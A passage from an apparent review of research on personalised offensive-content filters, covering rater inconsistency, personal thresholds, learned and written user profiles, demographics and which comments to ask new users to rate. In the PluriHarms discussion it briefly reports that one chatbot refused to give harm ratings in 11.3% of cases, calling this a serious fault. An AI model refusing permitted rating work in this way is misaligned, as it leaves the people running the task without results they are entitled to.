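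Language models that score posts for a filter are also sensitive to how the task is set up. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. Across designs, the share of tweets marked offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 points, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 across the five human layouts. Presenting tweets in batches of six lowered the share marked offensive by 5.9 points on average. Yet the models gave nearly the same labels when a design was repeated, with a median kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.91, compared with 0.76 between designs. A service that checks only whether its model gives consistent labels under one design could therefore miss this sensitivity. If the service later sends posts in batches to save money, thresholds learned from the old scores will hide different posts.

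### Fatigue, habituation and drift

In the last two layouts of Kern and colleagues, each question got fewer "yes" answers when it came on the second pass through the tweets. The share marked offensive was 59.0% on the first pass and 54.4% on the second, and the share marked hate speech was 33.5% and 31.8%. The researchers suggest fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch. Habituation would have a similar effect. Hada and colleagues warn that raters who have just read several highly offensive comments may no longer find a moderately offensive one offensive. They used comparisons partly to limit this effect, but did not measure it. If it is substantial, a sign-up form that starts with its worst examples will make new users look more tolerant than they are.

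Labelling can change a lot over a longer project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three people who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between them fell by more than 32 points over eight batches. Two of the three showed changes in how long they kept giving the same label, which the researchers read as a sign of labelling on autopilot. Stable ratings don't prove that a person is reading, since someone who always clicks "not offensive" never contradicts themselves.

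How readily a person applies a label can also shift from one day to another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether the wording of research papers was annoying, with 80 hidden repeats each. They gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of the repeats, and the few changes into and out of "annoying" showed no clear direction. But one person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, and was flat within each batch. Netflix ratings cluster by day in a similar way, though annoyance at prose is very different from offence at slurs.

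### Noise or a change of mind

Treating all of this variation as noise assumes that each person has one true reaction to a comment. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that for subjective questions, each label is a valid judgment. They would score a classifier against each rater's uncorrected labels separately, then average the scores. A filter has to suit Ana when she is reading, so if a comment upsets her on Monday but not on Friday, both reactions matter.

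Gordon and colleagues partly accept this, noting that someone who wavers might accept either decision, so a mismatch with one of their answers may matter little. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found some support for this in an experiment with 225 people. Participants saw made-up classifiers sort sentences by product, either laptop or jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but they seemed more accurate when the sentences they misclassified were harder for people to sort. If this holds for offensive content, users could be more satisfied than the ceiling on accuracy suggests.

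Two rounds of ratings cannot show why someone changed an answer. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that when people disagree with each other about a text, the text is subjective if each person's label stays the same and ambiguous if their labels change. When people agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, the cause might be systematic error or a shift in society's values. To test the scheme, they had two researchers classify the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two agreed only weakly on the offence texts (kappa 0.26), and across all four tasks their final classifications were not significantly related to how people had labelled the texts.

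Even when raters seem to have changed their minds together, the change can be noise. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first ratings. But the researchers had chosen many of the texts because the first ratings were far apart, which favours texts where someone had made a large error. The same pattern would appear if the raters had not changed their minds and simply did not repeat those errors.

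A better design would repeat ratings both within a session and months apart. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation and persuasion among teenagers, each person rated 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. Repeating this session two months later would give four ratings of each of the 30 texts per person. If every change is noise and p is 0.15, any two of the four match 74.5% of the time. If people have really changed their minds about 10% of the texts between sessions, ratings from the same session still match 74.5% of the time, but ratings from different sessions match only 0.9 × 74.5% + 0.1 × 25.5% = 69.6% of the time. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 1,300 pairs of ratings of each kind, or roughly 45 people if the pairs were independent.

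An extra session a few days after the first would help to separate passing moods from lasting change, because moods lower agreement between any two days, while lasting change lowers it mainly across the two months. Showing the texts in a new random order each time would keep order effects from being mistaken for either. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) provides a model that can then separate the influence of the preceding item from gradual learning or fatigue. The paper applies the model to smell ratings whose order was recorded, and an offensiveness study would need to record the order too.

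## Experiments that predict held-out ratings

People rate inconsistently, which limits how well any system can predict their next rating. Prediction experiments measure how close existing methods come to that limit, but only if the test ratings were not used to build the profile. Some of the best-known results do not clearly meet this condition.

### Personal thresholds

The simplest profile is a personal cut-off on a shared toxicity score. Kumar and colleagues calculated a cut-off for each participant from Perspective's scores, which run from 0 to 1, and reported that these raised accuracy by 86%.

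The researchers first marked the comments that each participant did not want to see. Then they tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 and kept the lowest one with the best F1. With all participants pooled, cut-offs from 0.18 to 0.49 did equally well and gave an accuracy of 0.37. Searching separately for each participant gave an average accuracy of 0.68. This is a rise of 31 percentage points, and the 86% is the relative increase calculated before rounding.

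A filter that hid nothing would probably have been right more than 60% of the time, because participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic and presumably a smaller share of the rest. The pooled cut-off did worse, with an accuracy of 0.37, because F1 does not count comments that are correctly shown. If someone wants 8 of 20 comments hidden, hiding all 20 gives an F1 of 0.57 and an accuracy of 40%. A higher cut-off that hides three of the eight and nothing else has an accuracy of 75% but an F1 of only 0.55, so the search would pick the cut-off that hides everything. For 21.6% of participants, the search picked a cut-off of 0, which hides every comment.

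Kumar and colleagues also seem to have tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 or so answers they used to set it, an advantage that a real filter would not have. They describe no separate set of ratings for testing. If someone decided whether to hide each of 20 comments by tossing a coin, no cut-off could predict their next decision better than chance, yet the cut-off that best fit the 20 decisions would agree with about 66% of them on average. With only five decisions, it would agree with about 78%. The effect in the Kumar data will be somewhat different because the search maximised F1 rather than accuracy. For participants who wanted nothing hidden, the researchers set the cut-off to 1, which automatically matches all of their answers.

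A fair test would set each person's cut-off using ten ratings and score it on the other ten. Personal cut-offs may well pass such a test, but the 86% doesn't measure how much they would help a user with future comments.

### Learned vectors and past ratings

Researchers have tested three richer kinds of profile on the Kumar ratings. All three tests held out about 5,000 comments and measured the mean absolute error on the 0-to-4 scale, so the results are roughly comparable.

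The jury learning system of Gordon and colleagues learns a vector for each participant. The test comments are less than 5% of the total, so the model has typically learned from about 19 of a person's 20 ratings.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, describe each participant in ordinary sentences instead. The description contains demographic details and the participant's answers to a short survey about what kinds of sites they use, whether they have seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they consider such comments a problem. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, receives this description followed by a comment and learns to predict the participant's rating of the comment.

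Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, add a person's past ratings to this kind of description. Their example input contains the person's ratings of "You're an idiot" (3) and "I respectfully disagree" (1), their survey answers and demographic details, and a request to predict their rating of "Why don't you go jump off a cliff?" In one version, a chat model (GPT-3.5 or Mistral) outputs the rating. In another, an OpenAI embedding model converts the whole text into 3,072 numbers, and a small trained network predicts the rating from them. Neither version stores a learned vector for each person, so both could accept a new user without retraining.

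| System | Comment text only | With demographics | With survey answers | With identity or past ratings | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | 0.90 | 0.81 | – | – | 0.61 (identity, demographics) |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 (identity) | 0.69 (demographics, survey) |
| Jaggi and colleagues, embeddings | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 (past ratings) | 0.61 (all three) |
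| Jaggi and colleagues, Mistral | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 (past ratings) | 0.69 (all three) |
| Jaggi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 (past ratings) | 0.72 (all three) |

Jury learning and the embedding version both reach an error of 0.61, but the first is a 32% improvement and the second 19%, because they start from different text-only models. The weaker text-only models are poor. About 53% of the Kumar ratings are 0, 17% are 1 and 30% are higher, so a system that always answered 0 would have an error of at least 0.77 and probably about 0.9. A large percentage gain from personalisation can therefore mean that the text-only model was bad.

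Even 19% is more than one would expect from the earlier worked example, where perfect knowledge of a person's sensitivity reduced the error by 11%. The example used a different error measure, which explains some of the gap. Another reason may be that a profile can predict how a person uses the scale as well as how sensitive they are. If a tenth of participants answer 0 every time, and the text-only model predicts 1 for them on average, recognising these people lowers the overall error by 0.1, whether they are tolerant or just clicking through. Most participants also gave all their ratings in one sitting, so they were in the same mood and saw the same screen layout for the held-out ratings as for those in the profile.

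Small differences between the embedding results are not reliable. Using past ratings alone gave an error of 0.66. Adding either survey answers or demographics raised it to 0.69, but adding both lowered it to 0.61. Extra information should not hurt that much, and the test set of 25,000 ratings is too large for sampling error to explain the increase. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause, and they could also explain part of the drop from 0.66 to 0.61.

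Jaggi and colleagues also may not have fully separated the histories from the test data. They define a person's history as the other texts that person rated, but don't say whether it excludes test comments. If it includes them, some test ratings appeared in the training inputs, in the histories attached to the same person's other comments. The effect is probably small, because the network was never trained to predict those ratings.

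Jaggi and colleagues had little success with neural collaborative filtering, which resembles jury learning in giving each person a learned vector. Their first attempt had an error of 1.12, which fell to 0.89 when they increased the vectors from 8 to 512 numbers, and then to 0.80 when they stopped updating the language model. The comparison model without vectors had an error of 0.81, but it already received the person's history, survey answers and demographics as text, so the vectors had less to add. Vectors of several hundred numbers are also hard to estimate from about 19 ratings, and jury learning's vectors have only 32 numbers. When Fleisig and colleagues put an identity number in front of the text, the error rose from 0.88 to 0.92. They suggest that a language model makes poor use of a meaningless label. Person vectors can work with this amount of data, but their success depends heavily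 on how the model uses them.

### Longer histories and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models that are now old. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how well past ratings predict new ones. It asked 100 US crowd workers to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Each language model received 100 of a person's ratings in its prompt and predicted the other 50. For comparison, it also predicted those 50 from all the workers' average ratings of the 100 requests. The errors below are in points on this 100-point scale.

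| Model | Given average ratings | Given the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.7 | 20.7 |

Giving a model a person's own ratings lowered its error by about a fifth, and this held for every model in the table. The models had not been trained on these participants, so each participant was in effect a new user who had already given 100 ratings. The differences between models are within the margins of error of about one point, and newer models did not predict noticeably better from the same history. All the models may have been nearly as accurate as people's inconsistency allows, but nobody rated a request twice, so the data cannot confirm this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to give a rating in 11.3% of cases, which would be a serious fault in a filter.

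The quality of the underlying text model mattered more than the profile. Li and colleagues tested SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model that can learn how much weight each person gives to different kinds of harm. Personal weights lowered its error from 36.1 to 31.1 points, but GPT-4.1 had an error of 26.3 points without ratings from anybody. A service with a weak shared classifier would probably gain more by replacing it than by adding profiles.

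These results apply only loosely to offensive content, because people judged how harmful a request was, and someone can consider a question about drugs harmful without being offended by it. The test requests were also not quite separate from the history. Li and colleagues generated the requests as milder and stronger versions of seed requests and allowed up to two from the same seed, so some test requests may have closely resembled requests in the history.

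Researchers have only begun to test models released in 2026. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) uses the PluriHarms ratings and one such model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model receives a request and the person's demographic and psychological details in place of past ratings. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) draws on more than twenty sets of labels. In one of its collections, raters say separately whether a text offends them and whether it would offend anyone. A personal filter needs this distinction, which most of these datasets lack.

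### Profiles in words

A long list of past ratings is hard for a user to check. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replace the list with a short written description. One language model, the encoder, receives some of a person's ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them, such as tolerance of profanity or discomfort with stereotypes. A second model, the decoder, receives only the profile and a new text, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained only the decoder, so that the encoder would keep writing profiles in ordinary English.

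Their test measures how much the profile improves those probabilities. For each held-out rating, it compares the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer with the probability from a decoder trained without any information about people:

usable information = average of [log₂ P(actual answer, given text and profile) − log₂ P(actual answer, given text)]

Suppose the text-only decoder gives a 50% chance that Ana will call a comment toxic, and the profile raises this to 70%. If she does call it toxic, the gain is log₂(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.49 bits. If she doesn't, the loss is 0.74 bits, because the probability of her actual answer fell from 50% to 30%. Over many such comments, a profile that is right 70% of the time gains an average of 0.12 bits per rating, while one that is right only 60% of the time gains about zero. The measure therefore penalises overconfidence, whereas F1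 depends only on which side of the cut-off a prediction falls.

Sorensen and colleagues trained on half the people in each dataset and tested on the other half, so the test measured predictions for new people. For each person, they randomly chose how many ratings to use for the profile, from two to all but two. The decoder then predicted the remaining ratings from the text alone or from the text plus one of the following: the profile, the original ratings as examples, or demographics.

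Examples worked best and written profiles usually came next, as they did on the Kumar data and DICES. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where demographics, which included political affiliation, did better than profiles. The quality of the encoder, the model that writes the profiles, also mattered. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro helped on all four large datasets, but those written by the smaller Gemma 2 models gave no significant improvement on DICES.

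Gemini's profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the examples. The examples may have contained little usable information, so this does not mean that the profiles predict 70% of ratings correctly. The 70% figure also seems to depend on training the decoder. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 without further training both to write the profiles and to make the predictions. Their profiles lowered the error from 26.3 to 23.3 points, while the ratings themselves lowered it to 19.6, so the profiles kept only about 45% of the improvement. The two studies use different measures, but in both the profiles leave out useful information. A service that already has a person's ratings will get better predictions by using them directly, and can show the user a written profile as an explanation.

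Such an explanation has to match what the system does. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same text and had Gemini match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was correct 96.3% of the time on the Kumar data and 95.5% on DICES. This is good evidence that the decoder responds to the meaning of a profile, at least for the largest differences. It doesn't show that the profile correctly describes the person, since different values can lead to the same ratings.

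### How many kinds of rater there are

If people fall into a few types, a service could assign a new user to a type instead of estimating a whole profile. Sorensen and colleagues looked for such types by picking 100 written profiles at random and having the decoder predict ratings from each. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that together best fitted the training raters. They assigned each new rater the one that best matched the ratings set aside for building that rater's profile.

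On DICES, two profiles kept 60% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as an individual profile for each rater. One of the two described high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other described strong reactions to negativity and sensitivity to potential harm. So most of what the system could learn about these raters was either their general level of sensitivity or how readily they ticked a box, and ratings cannot separate the two.

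On the Kumar data, the groups kept at least a fifth of the information but fell well short of individual profiles. The group descriptions were more specific, mentioning topics such as profanity, stereotypes and strong opinions. This may mean that reactions to social media comments depend more on topic than reactions to chatbot conversations do. If so, a single sensitivity level would work less well for users of a social media filter.

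The datasets differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast. The DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, so a typical profile summarised about 200. In the Kumar sample, people gave about 43 ratings each and a typical profile summarised about 21, which is less evidence for assigning someone to the right group. The DICES rule that one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe also gives more weight to a general tendency to say yes than to reactions to one subject. All DICES raters judged the same conversations, so the decoder had been trained on other people's ratings of every test conversation. The text-only decoder had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but a live filter would not have it.

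### Several language models with one profile

Gajewska and colleagues combine the ten thresholds described earlier with a group of language models. For each post, a manager model puts the thresholds into words and passes them to one to three expert models, prompted to act as a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. If the experts' answers differ, another model can imitate the user. A final model then classifies the post as hate speech or not for this person. All the models are GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts.

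On ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the whole system reached a macro F1 of 81.5 out of 100, and one shared filter reached 61.8. A single call to GPT-4.1-mini with the same profile reached 74.5. The profile therefore accounts for about two thirds of the reported improvement, and the division into experts accounts for the rest.

The choice of raters favours personalisation. Gajewska and colleagues divided raters into five bands from very strict to very lenient and aimed for 20 from each, but 35 of the 100 raters came from the two extreme bands. If severity has a standard deviation of about 0.7, the rough estimate given earlier for this dataset, only about 15% of all raters are that extreme. A shared filter works worst for these people, so the average gain from personalisation would probably be smaller for an ordinary group of users.

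A more serious doubt is that the figure of 81.5 probably comes from testing profiles on the same ratings used to build them. The test used 1,702 ratings from 100 people, an average of 17 each. The researchers had selected people who had given between 10 and 25 ratings, so this average is about what one would expect if the test used every rating these people had given. The researchers say they learned the thresholds from each person's ratings, and they describe no hold-out for this comparison. They do describe one for their learning-curve experiment, in which they built each profile from a person's first few ratings and tested it on the rest.

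The detailed results fit this suspicion.

| Rater's own label | System: hate speech | System: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 750 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 311 | 639 |

The system missed only 2 of the 752 items that individual raters had called hate speech. People repeat their own offence labels only about three quarters of the time on contested texts, so having so few misses suggests that the system may have already used those labels. This isn't proof, because the system flagged 62% of all items, and a filter that flags many items can miss few without having used the labels.

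The system wrongly flagged 311 (33%) of the 950 items that raters had found acceptable. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that seeing harmful content hurts people more than missing harmless content does. But ordinary feeds contain far less hate speech than the test did. If 10 of 1,000 posts were hate speech for the user and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would hide those 10 and about 324 acceptable posts, so 97% of the posts it hid would be acceptable. The real figure should be lower, because acceptable posts in a normal feed are easier to recognise than those in this dataset, but a user could still lose many posts they wanted to see.

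Gajewska and colleagues also point out that 81.5 is one point above the 80.5 scored by BERTweet, the best-scoring model without profiles. They took the BERTweet score from another study, which did not test the model on these 100 raters' labels. The two scores therefore don't show which system would serve individual users better.

### Demographics in place of ratings

A service could avoid asking for ratings if a few facts about a person predicted their sensitivity well enough. Kumar and colleagues found that groups differ on average after allowing for other characteristics. The odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who consider religion very important as for those who consider it unimportant, 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been the target of toxic content as for those who had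 not. If a participant who considers religion unimportant would rate 30% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar participant who considers it very important would rate about 44% toxic.

Fleisig and colleagues reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.69 by giving a model participants' demographics and survey answers, with no past ratings in its input. This does not necessarily show that such facts are enough for good individual predictions, because the training and test comments came from the same people, and fewer than 9% of the different combinations of answers belonged to more than one participant. The model could therefore learn that a particular combination goes with high ratings and predict high ratings for it in the test. In that case, it is using the person's past ratings after all.

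In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens by training Llama 3 8B on five collections of ratings, including offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments and the DICES-350 conversations. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identity number for the rater, or both. When the model predicted how raters from the training data would rate new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and identity numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identity number did not improve them further.

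The researchers then separated raters whose combination of characteristics was unique from raters who shared a common one. Demographics helped mainly with the unique raters and did not consistently help with the others. When the researchers repeated the experiment with raters absent from the training data, demographics hardly helped. If the model had learned how older women react to certain comments, it should have been able to apply that to an older woman it had no ratings from.

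This evidence does not justify dismissing demographics entirely, for two reasons. First, Orlikowski and colleagues used only four characteristics and left out religion, sexual orientation and experience of harassment, which had some of the largest effects in the Kumar survey. Second, Fleisig and colleagues got an error of 0.79 using only a participant's race, the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. That error was as low as with full demographics, even though 31 people on average shared each combination of answers, too many for the answers to identify most participants.

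Both points are weak compared with the rest of the evidence. In the same experiments, a model that received only the participant's gender had an error of 1.0, much worse than the 0.88 with no personal information. Adding one fact should not raise the error that much, so the results must vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the facts, and the improvement to 0.79 could partly be such variation. Sorensen and colleagues tested new people in the Kumar data with 18 demographic variables, far more than the four in *Beyond Demographics*, and still found little improvement. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in people's ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits, although much of the remaining variation came from the requests, which no trait could explain.

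Jaggi and colleagues had a model guess participants' demographics from other information about them, then used the guesses in place of the real details. The guesses were often wrong. For LGBTQ+ status, they were right only 38% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 81% of the time. Yet adding the guesses to past ratings and survey answers lowered the embedding version's error from 0.69 to 0.66. Since such inaccurate guesses cannot have given the model much information about participants' real backgrounds, an improvement of this size is weak evidence that background matters.

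By comparison, one rating removes 20% of the uncertainty about a person's sensitivity in the earlier worked example. Demographics would have to explain a fifth of the differences in sensitivity between people to be as useful, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they do. Asking people to rate five well-chosen comments is therefore a better use of a filter's sign-up form than questions about religion or sexuality, which many people would rather not answer. If a service has no ratings, demographics can at most adjust its starting estimate slightly.

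How a system uses demographics may also matter. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) prompts a language model to describe how a broad range of people would split over a post, then to state whether the rater's group tends to read that post differently and in which direction. The prompt forbids the model from stating how large the difference is. Unlike a fixed adjustment for every member of a group, this prompt lets the model answer that the group makes no difference for a given post.

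## Experiments with new and unusual users

A service that asks each new user for five ratings has to choose which five comments to show, and then predict what offends someone whose ratings were not used to train its model. Most of the experiments described so far tested people whose ratings were in the training data, so they provide little evidence about either problem.

### The first few ratings

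In 2021, Kanclerz and colleagues ran an early test of predicting labels for new people. They used labels from 2,450 people who had marked Wikipedia comments as aggressive or not, and trained a classifier on nine tenths of the people and tested it on the rest. For each person in the test group, the classifier received 1 to 20 of that person's earlier labels and predicted their labels for other comments.

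The team compared three kinds of profile. The simplest records how often the person sides with the majority. Another holds two average vectors, one for the comments the person called aggressive and one for those they did not. The most detailed keeps every comment the person labelled, along with their label and how other people voted.

| Profile | Labels from the person | Gain in F1 for "aggressive" over the text-only model |
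|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 4 | 5.7 points |
| Averaged comments | 4 | 7.3 points |
| Every comment kept | 18 | over 10 points |

With only one to three labels, the agreement profile did best, and it barely improved after 15 labels. Shrinkage should produce a curve of about this shape, with most of the benefit coming early.

The researchers excluded users who had labeled none of the comments they rated earlier as aggressive, because their labels gave the classifier no example of what they object to. Real services will have many users like that. The text-only model was also simple even for 2021, which may have inflated the gains.

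On the most controversial tenth of the comments, the best profile raised F1 from 21.3 to 44.0 out of 100. But people label these comments aggressive about half the time, so a filter that flagged all of them would have an F1 of about 67. Both models therefore flagged far too few. A cut-off that suits the whole collection, where 18% of labels are "aggressive", does not suit these comments.

Gajewska and colleagues plotted a learning curve for their filter with ten thresholds per person. They built each profile from a person's first 2 to 22 ratings and tested it on the rest, which avoids the overlap suspected in their main comparison. After two ratings, the filter beat the shared filter's macro F1 of 61.8, and they conclude that new users benefit immediately.

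The curve doesn't establish this, because it has no point at zero ratings. A new profile starts from the population medians, and a language model reads every post, so the system might beat the shared filter before anyone has rated anything. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the early lead to the shared filter's averaged profile, which they say is much worse than the default profile with a little feedback. To find out what two ratings add, one would have to compare the system's performance after two ratings with its performance after none.

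The group of people also changes along the curve. Each person needed at least three ratings left for testing, and nobody in the sample had more than 25, so the last point covers only people with exactly 25. The curve may rise or fall because different people remain. Following one fixed group from the first rating to the last would solve this.

In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy improved much more slowly as people gave more ratings. They varied the number of ratings per person in seven collections, five of them about hate, abuse or sexism. This number mattered more than the number of people or texts, and on most collections accuracy kept improving until each person had given a couple of hundred ratings.

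The 2021 test's figure of 4 to 15 labels is more encouraging, but the two curves measure different things. Many of Sarumi and colleagues' runs had 14 people or fewer. If 14 people give ten ratings each, the model has only 140 ratings from which to learn both what hate speech looks like and how the 14 people differ, and further ratings help with both. The classifier in the 2021 test had already learned what hate speech looks like from about 600,000 labels by other people, so it needed a new person's labels only to learn how that person differed. An established service, like that classifier, already has many other people's labels to learn from.

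### Which comments to ask about

Kanclerz and colleagues also tested which labels are most useful. They measured a comment's controversy with H(p) from the search formula given earlier, where p is now the share of raters who called the comment aggressive. Controversy is 1 when raters split evenly, 0.47 when one in ten disagrees with the rest, and 0 when all agree. They compared profiles built from the most controversial comments a person had rated, from controversial comments split equally between those the person had and had not called aggressive, from the comments most people found aggressive, and from random comments. The most controversial comments gave the best result at 17 of the 20 profile sizes for the profile that keeps every comment, and at 14 of 20 for the averaged profile. This agrees with the test theory described earlier, in which an answer is most informative when it is hardest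 to predict.

Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues (2023), in *PALS*, tried five rules for choosing the next comment to show a person.

| Rule | Prefers comments |
|---|---|
| Controversy | on which raters split most evenly |
| Var Ratio | where the largest share of raters disagreed with the majority |
| Ratio Distance | that more people flagged than the comments this person has rated so far |
| Stranger Count | rated by many people with whom this person shares no comments yet |
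| Average Minimal Conformity | whose earlier raters usually side with the majority |

The researchers used existing ratings to simulate choosing which texts each person would rate, adding up to 14 ratings per person. On the Wikipedia aggression labels, four ratings chosen by Controversy or Var Ratio led to better predictions than 14 random ones. Controversy also did best on the Wikipedia toxicity labels and on Unhealthy Conversations, a collection of news comments with eight labels such as "hostile" and "condescending". Improvement slowed after about 5, 8 and 12 added ratings in the three collections, respectively.

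The paper's headline figure, a gain of more than 30% over random choice, comes only from the Unhealthy Conversations collection. That gain is relative, and F1 in that collection stayed below 0.35 for every rule, so the absolute gain was at most about 0.08.

Another result from Unhealthy Conversations is hard to explain. For a yes-or-no label, Controversy and Var Ratio rank comments in the same order, since both rise as the vote gets closer to even. Yet Controversy was the best rule there and Var Ratio was worse than random. Combining eight labels could separate the two rules somewhat, but a gap that wide suggests the results for this collection are unstable. The team also tried more than 20 rules and published only the better ones, which tends to exaggerate how well the best rules work. The model also seems to have trained on some earlier ratings by the same people, in which case the four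 ratings were not its first information about them.

The finding that ratings of controversial comments are more informative than ratings of random ones is still fairly solid, because it appeared in both studies and has a clear explanation. It is also convenient to apply, because controversy depends only on other people's votes, so a service could show every new user the same short list of comments.

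Such a list works less well for unusual people. Suppose an average person would flag each comment on it half the time. Someone whose tolerance lowers the log-odds by 2 would flag each one only 12% of the time, so by the formula P × (1 − P) each answer provides 0.10 units of information instead of 0.25. After Ben has accepted two disputed comments, a third would add little information, so the system should show him a more offensive one. None of the five rules does this, because none uses the person's own answers to choose the next comment. The threshold searches described earlier do, and testing them on real ratings would be more useful than adding a sixth rule of this kind.

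### From one subject to another

The list should also cover several subjects, because it is impossible to tell from ratings on a single topic whether a user is sensitive to that topic or sensitive in general. In *Personalized Prediction of Offensive News Comments by Considering the Characteristics of Commenters*, Nakahara and Ushiama (2022) worried that a reader who had rated only comments on political news would get poor predictions for sports news. To avoid this, they proposed a profile that records what kind of commenter offends a reader, as well as what kind of comment.

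The researchers had 250 Japanese crowd workers each rate 400 comments on news from April to June 2022. Each worker's basic profile was the average vector of five comments they had found offensive in the first two weeks. The extended profile added an average vector for the people who wrote those comments. To obtain it, the researchers trained a language model to recognise which of 515 frequent commenters had written a given comment, then took the model's internal representation of each commenter's past posts.

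The first column of results below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The second is the share of readers who were offended by the comment the model ranked most likely to offend them.

| Model | Area under the curve | Top-ranked comment was offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.223 | – |
| Five offensive comments | 0.334 | 37.8% |
| Five offensive comments and their writers | 0.339 | 45.0% |

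Random guessing would give an area of about 0.16, the share of ratings in the test that were "offensive". Information about the reader helped a good deal, but information about the commenters helped only with the few comments at the top of the ranking. With a cut-off probability of 0.5, the extended model missed two thirds of the comments that readers found offensive, and 62% of the comments it flagged had not offended the reader. Nakahara and Ushiama judged this too poor for practical use.

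The experiment also doesn't show that the predictions had become independent of topic. The researchers split the ratings by date, so the same topics could appear in both the profile and the test. The commenter vectors come from people's comments and the news they commented on, so someone who comments only on politics probably has a vector that reflects politics.

The experiment also does not test how much a model can infer from five ratings alone. Each of the 192 readers had roughly 250 later ratings in the training data, if the comments were spread evenly over the three months. If a reader's five comments stayed the same throughout, their average would identify the reader as reliably as a name, and the model could have learned from those later ratings how readily that reader finds comments offensive. Apart from identifying the reader, a profile made of exactly five offensive comments does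 not record how many comments the reader had accepted.

A direct test would use profiles built from people's ratings on one subject to predict their ratings on another. Such tests are rare, and the closest experiments use a single classifier for all users. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected offensiveness labels for tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US presidential campaign and Black Lives Matter. They trained a classifier on two of the subjects and tested it on the third. When they trained it on 600 tweets on which raters agreed strongly, its F1 score averaged 0.719, and they found little sign that the classifier depended on the subjects it was trained on.

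Adding the most disputed tweets to the training data made the classifier worse, although disputed comments are the best ones for building a user's profile. When five raters split three to two on a tweet, the majority label is close to arbitrary, so training a classifier on it as if it were correct can make the classifier worse. The individual answers are still useful for building profiles because they show how the five people differ.

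Researchers could run the missing test on the same tweets. According to Sarumi and colleagues, 819 people labelled them, averaging 66 labels per person. Giving the model a learned marker for each person raised macro F1 on this collection from 73.0 to 77.7, but the experiment did not separate the tweets by subject. If enough people labelled tweets on more than one subject, researchers could build each profile from, say, the Covid-19 labels and check how much of that gain remains on the election tweets.

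The shared text model can also fail when the subject changes. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites a comparison of four English collections in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when a classifier trained on one collection labeled another. The drop occurs partly because the collections cover different topics and partly because their labels follow different definitions of offensiveness. In a personal filter, such errors would also distort users' profiles, as language models' errors about particular targets do.

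### People who disagree with everyone else

High average accuracy can hide poor predictions for people with unusual reactions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, by Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, is the broadest study of who gets poor predictions. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 sets of ratings, ranging from simple averages to matrix factorization and language models with a separate output for each person.

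For every person, they measured the error on held-out ratings as the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. They also calculated a disagreement score, which is the share of a text's other raters who gave a different answer, averaged over the texts the person rated. Sparsity is the share of texts that the person did not rate. A regression then related the three:

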